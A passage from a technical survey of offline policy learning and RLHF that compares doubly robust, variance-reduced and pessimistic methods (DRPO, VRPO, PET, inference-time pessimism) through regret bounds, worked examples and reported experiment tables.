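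A longer log changes the result. The table assumes that the model keeps overestimating B by 0.3, as a misspecified model would.

| Rows in the log | Standard error for most rare actions | Chance of choosing a rare action | Expected regret, doubly robust | Regret, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 95% | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.08 | 68% | 0.068 | 0.1 |
| 16,000 | 0.04 | 6% | 0.006 | 0.1 |

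So debiasing does lead to a better policy once the noise in the estimates is small compared with the differences between actions.

### How fast regret falls

Athey and Wager prove a general version of this result for two actions, such as offering a job seeker a training course ($a=1$) or not ($a=0$). They give each person in the log a doubly robust score for the gain from treatment:

$$\hat\Gamma_i=\hat r(x_i,1)-\hat r(x_i,0)+\frac{a_i-\hat e(x_i)}{\hat e(x_i)\,(1-\hat e(x_i))}\,\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big),$$

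where $\hat e(x)$ is the estimated probability that the logging policy treats someone with context $x$. The search then looks for the policy in the class $\Pi$ that treats the people with the highest total score.

Suppose a coin flip decided who took the course, and the model predicts that one person has a 60% chance of finding work with the course and a 50% chance without it. If that person took the course and found work, the score is $0.1+2\times0.4=0.9$. If they took it and found no work, the score is $0.1-2\times0.6=-1.1$. A single score is a poor estimate of one person's gain, but over many people like this one the scores average 0.1, which is the true gain if the predictions are right. Such scores can therefore be used to choose among policies that treat large groups alike, because that choice depends on the average score in each group.

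Athey and Wager show that the expected regret against the best policy in $\Pi$ is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\,S}{n}},$$

apart from a factor that equals one unless treatment effects are exceptionally large compared with the noise. Here $C$ is a fixed constant, $S$ is the variance of the scores under the policy where it is smallest, and $d$ is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible the policy class is. It is the largest number of people to whom the class can assign treatments in every possible combination. The class "treat everyone above some age" has $d=1$, because it can't treat the younger of two people without also treating the older.

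The theorem allows the policy class to grow with the number of logged rows $n$, but $d$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Decision trees meet this condition if their depth grows no faster than a fraction of $\log_2 n$. A neural network with millions of weights is too flexible for the bound to be informative on a log of a few thousand rows.

The theorem also requires overlap, meaning that everyone had at least some fixed chance $\eta$ of receiving either action, because $S$ grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. It further requires cross-fitting, a product of the two auxiliary models' errors that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and a search that finds the true maximum. Earlier guarantees of this kind required known logging probabilities. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes the extension to observational data, where those probabilities are unknown, as the main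 contribution. The bound holds only for logs longer than a threshold that depends on features of the problem the analyst usually doesn't know.

It may seem surprising that orthogonality survives a search, since the search could favour whichever policy has the largest bias. The product formula for the bias explains why this does little harm. A policy's probabilities sum to one in each context, so for every policy

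$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\Delta(x,a)\,\delta(x,a)\Big]\Big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a\big|\Delta(x,a)\,\delta(x,a)\big|\Big].$$

The choice of policy determines which errors are added up but doesn't change them, and each is the product of an error in the fitted reward model and an error in the fitted weights. Athey and Wager prove that replacing the true auxiliary functions with fitted ones shifts the estimates by less than order $1/\sqrt n$ for all policies at once. They note that importance weighting with estimated probabilities can match the doubly robust estimator for one fixed policy, but that it is far from obvious that this would hold over a whole class of policies.

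The random error is harder to avoid. In the ten-action example, the standard error of 0.16 is already larger than the 0.1 at stake, so a bound of this form is uninformative at 1,000 rows. A better estimator could not remove the problem in general, since Athey and Wager also prove that, for some populations, every method has a worst-case regret of at least about $0.33\sqrt{dS/n}$ when the log is long. The hard cases have treatment effects of roughly $1/\sqrt n$, because mistakes add almost no regret when effects are much smaller, and the right choice is obvious when they are much larger.

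Their test on real data used 19,170 people from a Californian welfare-to-work programme. They pooled four counties with different treatment rates and measured benefit as quarterly income minus an assumed cost of \$140. A two-question decision tree chosen with doubly robust scores improved on random assignment by \$81, and one chosen with importance weighting improved on it by \$55. Each figure has a standard error of \$28, so the doubly robust tree's advantage over the other is uncertain. Treating everyone whose predicted gain exceeded the cost did about as well as the better tree, at \$80. Those predictions came from a causal forest, which is fitted with an orthogonal method, so the result doesn't show how well an uncorrected model would do.

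### Search error and auxiliary error

Foster and Syrgkanis (2019), in *Orthogonal Statistical Learning*, extend the theory to almost any learning method. The analyst fits the auxiliary models on one half of the log and searches for a policy on the other half. Let $b(\pi)$ be the bias that the fitted auxiliary models cause for policy $\pi$, so that with unlimited rows in the second half the search would see $V(\pi)+b(\pi)$. The regret then splits into two parts:

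$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\big[V(\pi^*)+b(\pi^*)\big]-\big[V(\hat\pi)+b(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{search error}}+\underbrace{b(\hat\pi)-b(\pi^*)}_{\text{auxiliary error}}.$$

The second part can be as large as the error in the fitted reward for the plug-in rule, but it is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ for an orthogonal estimate, where $\varepsilon$ is the auxiliary models' error. The resulting theorem bounds regret by the search error plus $C\varepsilon^2$. The constant $C$ depends on the problem and can be large when overlap is poor, because the estimate divides by the logging probabilities.

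The theorem requires a stronger form of orthogonality than estimating one number does. Small errors in the auxiliary estimates must have no first-order effect at any policy, because the search could end at any of them. Foster and Syrgkanis call this universal orthogonality and show that the doubly robust objective has it. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same property to learn a whole function of the context, and notes that it protects the learning objective, not just a single estimate.

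Neither learning method has to be of a particular kind, and the policy class doesn't have to contain the best possible policy. The search error still depends on the size of the class and the noise in the scores. Foster and Syrgkanis reduce this error by penalising policies with highly variable scores, which is a form of pessimism.

In the ten-action example, the main source of regret changes from auxiliary error under the plug-in rule to search error under the doubly robust rule. The plug-in rule has an auxiliary error of 0.3 and a search error of $0.6-0.8=-0.2$, which sum to its regret of 0.1. With known logging probabilities, the doubly robust rule has an auxiliary error of exactly zero for every policy, so its regret of 0.095 is all search error.

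### Doubly robust preference optimization

Xu and colleagues apply the idea to language models. Their method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), starts from the estimator for comparisons described earlier. Let $\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi)$ be the estimated probability that a judge prefers the new policy's response to the reference model's. DRPO trains the policy to maximize

$$\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

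At each training step, the policy generates two or three new responses to a prompt, and a preference model compares them with a logged response. Training raises the probability of responses that do well in this comparison. The correction then uses the recorded choice. If a logged response won and the preference model had given it a 70% chance, the residual is 0.3, and training also raises that response's probability in proportion to 0.3 times its weight.

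Assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds, Xu and colleagues compare upper bounds on the regret of DPO, DRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that they use to train the policy on a fitted reward, as in the plug-in rule. In the table, $\varepsilon_r$ is the error in the fitted reward, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the relative error in the reference model's probabilities, and $c$ is a positive constant. The table omits other constants and smaller terms.

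| Method | Effect of the KL penalty | Sampling error | Auxiliary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | $\beta$ | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $\varepsilon_r$ |
| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta}$ | $\sqrt{d/n}\,/\beta$ | $\varepsilon_\pi$ |
| DRPO | $\beta$ | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $\varepsilon_r\,\varepsilon_\pi$ |

If both errors are 0.1, the last column is 0.1 for PPO and DPO but 0.01 for DRPO. But a lower upper bound doesn't prove lower regret. For example, an error that is the same for every response raises $\varepsilon_r$ but causes no regret. Xu and colleagues respond that the PPO and DPO bounds are tight in some settings, such as when a constant error in the reference model leaves DPO with constant regret.

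The constants matter more than they appear to in the table. The DRPO bound assumes that no policy in the class gives any response more than $W$ times its probability under the reference model. The main result treats $W$ as fixed, but the proofs show how the bounds depend on it. Ignoring logarithms, DRPO's sampling error is $W\sqrt{d/n}$ and its auxiliary error is $W\varepsilon_r\varepsilon_\pi$. PPO's sampling error doesn't depend on $W$, and its auxiliary error is $\sqrt W\,\varepsilon_r$.

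DRPO therefore has the smaller auxiliary term only if $\varepsilon_\pi$ is below roughly $1/\sqrt W$. With weights up to 100, this means the reference probabilities must be accurate to within about 10%. Even then, DRPO's sampling term is 100 times PPO's, so with $d=1$ DRPO needs 10,000 times as many comparisons to make the two terms equal. DPO's bound is even more demanding because it requires every possible response to have at least a fixed minimum probability under the reference model. With a million possible responses, that minimum can't exceed one in a million, and a language model can write far more than a million responses.

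DRPO limits the variance by clipping the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5. In the ten-action example, with the correct weight of 100 capped at 2.5, the correction would remove only 2.5% of the model's error, and the estimate for "always B" would fall from 0.8 to 0.79. The cap matters less while the policy stays near the reference model, because most weights are then close to 1. It matters most for the responses whose probability has risen most, and these are also the most likely to have overestimated rewards. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that high variance may remain a problem when the policy differs substantially from the reference model.

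### Tests of the estimate and of the policy

In the film-review test described earlier, DRPO was used to estimate the value of one policy trained with DPO. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimates, where the true value is a probability.

| Correct components | 500 comparisons | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
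| Preference model and reference model | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Preference model only | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Reference model only | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The error is lower when one component is correct, as the theory predicts. But when only the reference model is correct, the error stops falling at 0.13, although a doubly robust estimate should converge to the truth. This is probably because the test capped the weights at 100, which is 40 times the cap DRPO uses in training.

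Tests of the trained policies used two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, the public reference model had been trained on a filtered version of the data, so its probabilities were somewhat wrong. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries, with instructions to prefer the shorter one if it was clear and kept the main idea. DRPO beat all seven variants of DPO:

| Opponent | DRPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 57.5% |
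| Conservative DPO | 63.5% |
| Robust DPO | 65.0% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 72.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| IPO | 98.5% |

DRPO also beat PPO and ordinary DPO. This result fits the theory, because DPO's bound is worst when the reference model is inaccurate.

Xu and colleagues tested DRPO on dialogue with two preference models. The version with a general preference model, which doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, did best on prompts like those in the training data. The Bradley-Terry version beat PPO 57% of the time and was about equal to DPO. Another test used a broader set of instructions and compared each method with the starting model, which had been trained to imitate the dataset's responses but not on people's preferences between them. DRPO with the general preference model won 84.8% of these comparisons. Three methods designed for noisy labels won 84.3% (conservative DPO),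 85.7% (robust DPO) and 90.9% (distributionally robust DPO).

Xu and colleagues suggest that DRPO would improve if its preference model also allowed for label noise. But DRPO's correction would partly undo that improvement, because it pulls the estimate back toward the recorded labels, including their noise.

These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of debiasing. PPO and the Bradley-Terry version of DRPO use the same reward model, but PPO maximizes the fitted reward while DRPO maximizes a probability of winning. When a response's lead in fitted reward over another response grows from 3 to 6, its predicted chance of winning rises only from 95% to 99.8%. DRPO therefore gains less than PPO from extreme fitted rewards, even before any correction. Training the same objective with and without the correction would separate the effect of debiasing from the effect of the objective.

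### Reducing variance without removing bias

A second method from the same research group works mainly on the random error. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, call it variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). It keeps a simple main model, such as the one implied by DPO, and first trains a more flexible auxiliary preference model. Let $\ell$ be the main model's loss on a comparison with its recorded label $z$, and $\bar\ell$ its average loss if the auxiliary model supplied the label. VRPO minimizes

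$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\ell(\text{logged pair}_i,z_i)-\bar\ell(\text{logged pair}_i)+\mathbb{E}\big[\bar\ell(\text{new pair})\mid x_i\big]\Big],$$

where the new pairs come from the reference model. If the reference model also wrote the logged pairs, the last two terms cancel on average. They leave the target of the fit unchanged and remove some of the luck in which responses the log happens to contain.

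Suppose the longer answer is more detailed in half of all pairs, where it wins 90% of the time, and padded in the other half, where it wins 30%. The main model can't distinguish the two kinds of pair, so it fits a single win rate, which should be 60%. With 500 labels, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, partly because the log may contain too many pairs of one kind. An auxiliary model that detects padding, together with unlimited new pairs, removes the error due to this imbalance and lowers the standard error to 1.7 points. If the longer answer won 60% of the time in both kinds of pair, the mix wouldn't affect the estimate and VRPO wouldn't improve it.

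Ye and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. For long logs, VRPO has lower variance than the original method when the main model is misspecified, and the same variance when it is correct. They also split expected regret into the regret of the best-fitting main model, plus a term that grows with the variance of the fit, plus a smaller remainder. VRPO reduces only the variance term and leaves the regret from the main model's systematic error unchanged.

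In a film-review test, a known classifier supplied the true reward, so Ye and colleagues could measure the policies themselves. Out of a maximum average reward of 1, VRPO reached about 0.95 for most sampling temperatures when both the auxiliary model and the reference model were correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when only one was, and less than 0.8 when neither was. A version that used DPO's own fitted reward as the auxiliary model still beat DPO.

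For dialogue, the two papers report identical results for the methods they share, so the table combines them. It shows how often each method beat the same fine-tuned starting model on the broader set of instructions, before and after adjusting for response length.

| Method | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| VRPO | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| Robust DPO | 85.7% | 86.9% |
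| DRPO | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| DPO | 84.1% | 83.9% |
| DPO with a hinge loss | 79.5% | 80.6% |

DRPO leads ordinary DPO by less than one point before the length adjustment. VRPO's advantage over DPO with a hinge loss is more informative, because VRPO was built on the same loss. On prompts from the dialogue dataset, VRPO won 81% to 84% of direct comparisons with hinge-loss DPO. On the Reddit summaries, where the reference model was inaccurate and the two extra terms no longer cancelled exactly, VRPO still beat DPO, but by less.

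Lower variance may not explain all of this gain. The theory uses the exact average over new pairs, while Ye and colleagues approximate it by sampling one pair per prompt. In the example with padded answers, using one new pair for each logged pair would bring the standard error back to 2.2 points, because random variation in the new pairs replaces the variation in the old ones. Drawing fresh pairs throughout training would avoid this problem. The auxiliary model may also have helped because it was a general preference model, which can represent patterns the main model can't.

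## What does pessimism add?

The doubly robust rule fails in the ten-action example because it treats an estimate from ten rows and one from 900 as equally reliable. A pessimistic rule subtracts a margin of error from each estimate to get a lower confidence bound on the policy's value, then chooses the policy with the highest bound.

### The guarantee

Let $R(\pi)$ be the margin of error for policy $\pi$, and suppose that $|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|\le R(\pi)$ for all policies at once. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound $\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)$, then for any policy $\pi$

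$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi)-2R(\pi).$$

The outer steps use the margins, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher lower bound than $\hat\pi$. Setting $\pi=\pi^*$ shows that the regret is at most $2R(\pi^*)$. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a folklore result that holds whatever the structure of the problem.

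For the plug-in rule, the same margins guarantee only that regret is at most $R(\pi^*)+R(\hat\pi)$, and the winner's curse can make $R(\hat\pi)$ very large. Pessimism replaces that term with $R(\pi^*)$, the uncertainty of the best policy. Since the inequality holds for any $\pi$, the chosen policy also does nearly as well as any good policy that the log covers well, even if the log covers the best policy poorly.

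The margins must hold for all policies at once because the search could select any of them. With eleven actions, a simple way to get 95% confidence is to allow each action an error probability of 5%/11, which means subtracting 2.61 standard errors instead of the usual 1.64. For a million policies, it would mean subtracting about 5.3.

In the ten-action example, A's lower bound is then about $0.6-2.61\times0.016\approx0.56$. The highest estimate among the rare actions is 0.75 on average, with a standard error of 0.16, so its lower bound is about 0.33 and the pessimistic rule chooses A. If the errors are normal with known standard errors, the pessimistic rule chooses a rare action in only about 1.5% of logs, compared with 95% for a rule that uses the doubly robust estimates alone.

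However, this result depends on A being the best action. Suppose instead that B's fitted reward of 0.8 is correct. B's average lower bound is then only about 0.47, so the pessimistic rule still chooses A in about three quarters of logs.

| Rule | Expected regret if B is worth 0.5 | Expected regret if B is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fitted reward | 0.1 | 0 |
| Highest doubly robust estimate | 0.095 | 0.10 |
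| Highest lower bound | 0.002 | 0.15 |

### Is pessimism better in the worst case?

In *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) describe a problem where the plug-in rule fails even with more data. The best action always gives a reward of 0.99, and every other action gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. The logging policy takes the best action half the time, the second action a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on.

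If there are enough actions, a log of any length has some action that appears only once or twice on average. The chance that it appears exactly once is at least 10%, and half the time that single reward is 1, which is more than 0.99. Each such mistake has a regret of 0.49, so the plug-in rule's expected regret stays above 0.02. A longer log only changes which action causes the problem. The proof counts only one of the rare actions, so the actual regret can be higher. With 20 actions and 1,000 rows, at least one rare action has a perfect record in about two thirds of logs, and the expected regret is about 0.33.

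Pessimism avoids this mistake because the best action appears in about half the log's rows, so its estimate has a small margin of error, while the estimate for an action with one row has a large margin. With $k$ actions and $n$ rows, the expected regret of pessimism is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(kn)/n}$.

This example favours pessimism by making the best action the most common one. Xiao and colleagues consider what happens if the best action can be any of them. They fix the number of rows $n_i$ for each action and study every rule that chooses the highest value of

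$$\text{average reward}_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives pessimism, zero gives the plug-in rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives optimism, which favours actions with little data. Xiao and colleagues prove that, as long as $|\alpha|$ is not too large, all of these rules have the smallest possible worst-case regret up to logarithmic factors, a property called minimax optimality. That regret is roughly $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of rows for the rarest action. No rule can reliably find the best action if it might be the rarest one.

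The rules do well on different problems. Pessimism needs many rows for one good action. Optimism needs many rows for every action worse than some good action, so that it can rule those worse actions out. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem.

There are still two arguments for pessimism. First, if a random half of ten actions have many rows and the rest have one each, pessimism has a better regret bound than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases, the exception being when the well-recorded actions are exactly the five worst. Second, if regret is divided by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, pessimism is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the plug-in and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. But dividing this way presupposes that regret should be small when the best action is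 easy to evaluate, which is what pessimism guarantees.

In *Policy learning "without" overlap*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) prove that pessimism is minimax optimal for a different set of problems. They require the logging policy to take the best policy's action with probability at least $C_*$, but allow all other actions to be arbitrarily rare. Every method then has a worst-case regret of at least $0.12\sqrt{d/(C_*n)}$, where $d$ measures the flexibility of the policy class, and pessimism matches this up to logarithmic factors. The construction by Li and colleagues belongs to this set, with $C_*=\tfrac12$, and the plug-in rule fails on it. Whether pessimism is the better choice therefore depends on whether the logging policy often took good actions. Past decisions by a doctor or an established website probably meet this condition better than a log of early experiments.

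### How to build the penalty

When there are few contexts and actions, the margin can depend on row counts. Li and colleagues describe a rule that subtracts a multiple of $1/\sqrt{n(x,a)}$ from the average reward of action $a$ in context $x$, where $n(x,a)$ is the number of rows in the log with that context and action. Counting rows doesn't work for prompts or patient histories, which rarely occur twice. If the reward is a linear function of known features, the margin can instead depend on how often the log contains similar combinations of features.

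Another option is to use the variance of the weighted rewards. *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) describes an earlier method that estimates this variance from the log and subtracts a multiple of its square root from the policy's score. The estimate can be badly wrong for very rare actions. For example, if a log contains no B, the estimated variance for "always B" is zero, so its pessimistic score is still 0.8 and the method chooses it.

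Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by using the known logging probabilities. They estimate each policy's value with doubly robust scores and subtract $\beta$ times the largest of three measures of uncertainty. One of them is

$$\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{\pi_0(\pi(x_i)\mid x_i)}\Big)^{1/2},$$

which counts every row, whether or not the logging policy took the action that $\pi$ would take. For "always B" it equals 1 when B has a probability of 0.001, even if B never appears in the log. At a probability of 0.01 it is 0.32, and for "always A" it is 0.03.

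The resulting bounds hold however wrong the fitted reward is, because known logging probabilities keep doubly robust estimates unbiased. Unlike Athey and Wager's theorem, they don't require overlap for bad policies. But they do require known probabilities, and Jin and colleagues expect that extending them to estimated probabilities will be difficult, since the log contains little evidence about the probability of an action it almost never includes.

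The theoretical penalty is too large to use directly. In the ten-action example, the theorem requires a $\beta$ of about 59, so the margin for "always A" is about 2, even though rewards only range from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues choose $\beta$ by cross-validation instead. In their simulations with ten actions, pessimism did better than the unpenalized doubly robust rule when the best actions were well recorded. When each action alternated between common and rare, a small penalty helped but a large one could hurt. When the best actions were very rare, both methods did badly. On 33 public datasets, pessimism improved many of the learned policies, but made little difference when the logging policy explored all actions fairly evenly.

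A further difficulty is computational. The square root of a sum over rows does not split into a separate score for each row, which is what most training algorithms need. Jin and colleagues handle this by repeatedly replacing the penalty with a simpler approximation. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins replace it with a pseudo-loss, the average of

$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a\mid x_i)}$$

over the rows. Subtracting $\beta$ times this average is equivalent to subtracting $\beta/\pi_0(a\mid x_i)$ from the reward of each action in row $i$. A single run of an ordinary supervised-learning algorithm can then find the policy. In 24 simulated environments, the method was broadly better than importance weighting without a penalty.

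The pseudo-loss is a cruder measure of uncertainty than the variance, and Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins prove a weaker guarantee for it. It is 1.1 for "always A" and 100 for "always B", so it ranks them correctly. But for the logging policy itself, every ratio is 1 and the pseudo-loss is 11, the number of actions, even though we can estimate that policy's value very accurately from the log. For a language model, it would be the number of possible responses. The pseudo-loss therefore works better for policies that choose one action in each context than for policies that spread their probability widely.

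### Pessimism with comparison data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that the plug-in rule can also fail when the feedback consists of comparisons. They assume Bradley-Terry labels and a reward that is linear in known features. Their example has four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the log |
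|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with response 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Only one comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives information about the first feature. Response 3 is better, but response 2 wins 27% of the time. When it does, the maximum-likelihood fit gives the first feature a positive weight, so the plug-in rule chooses response 1 or 2, with a regret of at least 1. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 don't help, because those responses differ only in the second feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret stays above 0.1 for any $n$.

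Response 4 never appears in the log, but its reward relative to response 3 can be estimated accurately because the two differ only in the second feature. If the margins measure uncertainty relative to response 3, response 4's margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, while response 2's does not. The pessimistic rule has regret of order $1/\sqrt n$ with high probability. A response that is absent from the log can still have a small margin if the model's assumptions connect it to the recorded comparisons.

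The choice of baseline matters because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Without a baseline, the uncertainty about a response's reward can be unlimited, even if the response appears in every comparison. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

This calculation isn't directly practical for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations such as conservative Q-learning, a method from sequential reinforcement learning, and see their result as justifying KL regularization. But a KL penalty measures distance from the reference model rather than uncertainty about the reward, and Wu and colleagues prove that with this penalty even the plain fitted reward can be a good choice.

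### Pessimism at inference time

Some methods apply pessimism when a language model generates its answer, without retraining it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take a fitted reward as given and measure its error by

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a))^2\big],\qquad C(\pi)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)},$$

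where $C(\pi)$ describes how poorly the reference model overlaps with a policy. It is 1 for the reference model, and 100 for a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1%. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives a margin of error for every policy at once:

$$\Big|\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\big(\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a)\big)\Big|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}.$$

The guarantee above limits the regret of choosing the policy with the highest lower bound to at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$. Huang and colleagues prove that every method has a regret of at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ on some problem, where $C$ limits how large $C(\pi^*)$ can be, so no method can do much better in general. If $C=100$ and the typical error $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the regret on that problem is at least 0.125. The error $\varepsilon$ includes systematic mistakes as well as random ones, so the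 guarantee doesn't require a correctly specified reward model.

Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the chi-squared divergence, which is $C(\pi)-1$, instead of the KL divergence. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}C(\pi)$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\max\Big(0,\frac{\hat r(x,a)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability now rises in a straight line with its fitted reward instead of exponentially. The difference is large in the earlier example with an ordinary response, a good one, and a confident but wrong one that the fitted reward overestimates.

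| Penalty | Share of wrong responses | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\beta=0.10$ | 24% | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Chi-squared, $\beta=0.065$ | 8% | 0.72 | 0.65 |

At nearly the same fitted reward, the chi-squared penalty gives fewer wrong responses and a higher true reward. It still needs a suitable $\beta$, since the policy puts all its probability on the wrong response when $\beta$ is 0.002 or less.

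Huang and colleagues implement the penalty by rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference model and accepts each with a probability that depends on its target weight. Drawing more responses brings the output closer to the target policy but does not change the target. But in best-of-N sampling, a larger N makes the sample more likely to contain an overestimated response. In the example, a sample of 100 responses includes the wrong one 63% of the time, and best-of-N then always selects it. In one experiment on school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy did not fall.

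### Training a pessimistic reward model

The penalty can also be part of the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary fitted reward and then fine-tune it with a method called PET. For a reward model $r$, let $\pi_r$ be the policy that samples $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score under $r$. PET looks for the reward model that minimizes

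$$\big[\text{average } r \text{ under } \pi_r\big]-\big[\text{average } r \text{ under } \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]+\beta\,\big[\text{prediction loss on the comparisons}\big].$$

At each step, the method generates the best-of-N responses, lowers their scores relative to the reference model's responses, and checks the new reward model against the recorded comparisons. Lowering a response's score increases the prediction loss if the comparisons show that the response is good, but the score can fall if they contain little information about it. Here $\beta$ is the weight on fitting the data, so a smaller $\beta$ means more pessimism.

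Xu, Kang and colleagues tested PET on summaries with a one-billion-parameter language model. Another language model judged the results against summaries written by people. With best-of-N sampling, the win rate was between 36.6% and 39.2% for the pessimistic reward, depending on $N$, and between 28.4% and 34.2% for the ordinary one. They also used each reward to train a policy with PPO, with and without KL regularization:

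| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward produced very poor summaries, while training on the pessimistic reward gave the best result in the table. But the ordinary reward with a KL penalty was only 0.6 points behind. On this task, the pessimistic reward seems to be more a substitute for KL regularization than an improvement on it.

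Combining the two lowered the win rate to 36.0%. Xu, Kang and colleagues interpret this as over-pessimism, because the KL penalty excludes good policies that are far from the reference model. The policy with a divergence of 114 shows that such policies exist. However, a weaker penalty might have lowered the win rate less.

On film reviews, PPO with the pessimistic reward and no KL penalty reached an average sentiment score of 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with the ordinary reward and a KL penalty. The model that computed this score had also labelled the training comparisons, so the labels did not differ systematically from the true reward. The theoretical guarantee for PET likewise assumes Bradley-Terry labels and a model family that contains the true reward.

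### Model error and biased labels

A lower bound protects against only the errors that its margin includes. Suppose the margin covers random error but the estimate for policy $\pi$ also has a systematic error $b(\pi)$. Repeating the derivation of the guarantee gives

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2R(\pi^*)+b(\hat\pi)-b(\pi^*).$$

More data can reduce $R(\pi^*)$ but need not reduce the other two terms. In the dose example, the log is infinitely long, so the fitted line's standard error is zero. The lower bound then equals the estimate, and pessimism chooses the same worthless dose as the plug-in rule. Pessimism can fail in the same way with a short log. If a misspecified model uses data from other actions to estimate B's reward as 0.8, with a standard error of 0.02, B's lower bound is about 0.75 and pessimism chooses B over A.

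Pessimism helps with model error if the margins account for that error. In the refugee example, the log has few people at location A. A valid bound would include the error that the ridge penalty causes there, and the false gain from moving people to A would disappear. When the logging probabilities are known, doubly robust scores remove the fitted reward's systematic error, so the margin only needs to cover random error.

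Biased labels are harder to handle because neither the scores nor the margins account for the bias. In the earlier example of raters who overrate B for its confident tone, the pessimistic rule chooses B in only about 25% of logs with 1,000 rows, because B is rare and has a wide margin. With 4,000 rows, it chooses B in about 81% of logs. The longer log makes the policy worse because it narrows the margin around the wrong value.

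If raters prefer long answers and the log contains many of them, the margins for long answers are small from the start, so pessimism penalizes unfamiliar short answers more. PET has the same limitation because a reward model without the bias towards long answers would predict the recorded choices less well, which would increase the prediction loss.

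## When is the plain fitted reward good enough?

Pessimism needs a margin of error for every policy, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Language-model training usually includes a simpler safeguard, the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that with this penalty the plug-in rule, which they call greedy sampling, learns at the same rate as earlier pessimistic methods. The rule is to fit the reward, put it into the closed-form formula for the KL-regularized policy, and sample responses from the result.

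### How the KL penalty limits the damage

In the ten-action example, the plug-in rule without a penalty always picks the overestimated action B. The table shows the effect of adding a KL penalty with the logging policy as the reference.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Probability of B | Regret if B is worth 0.5 | Regret if B is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3% | 0.008 | 0.200 |
| 0.10 | 7% | 0.011 | 0.189 |
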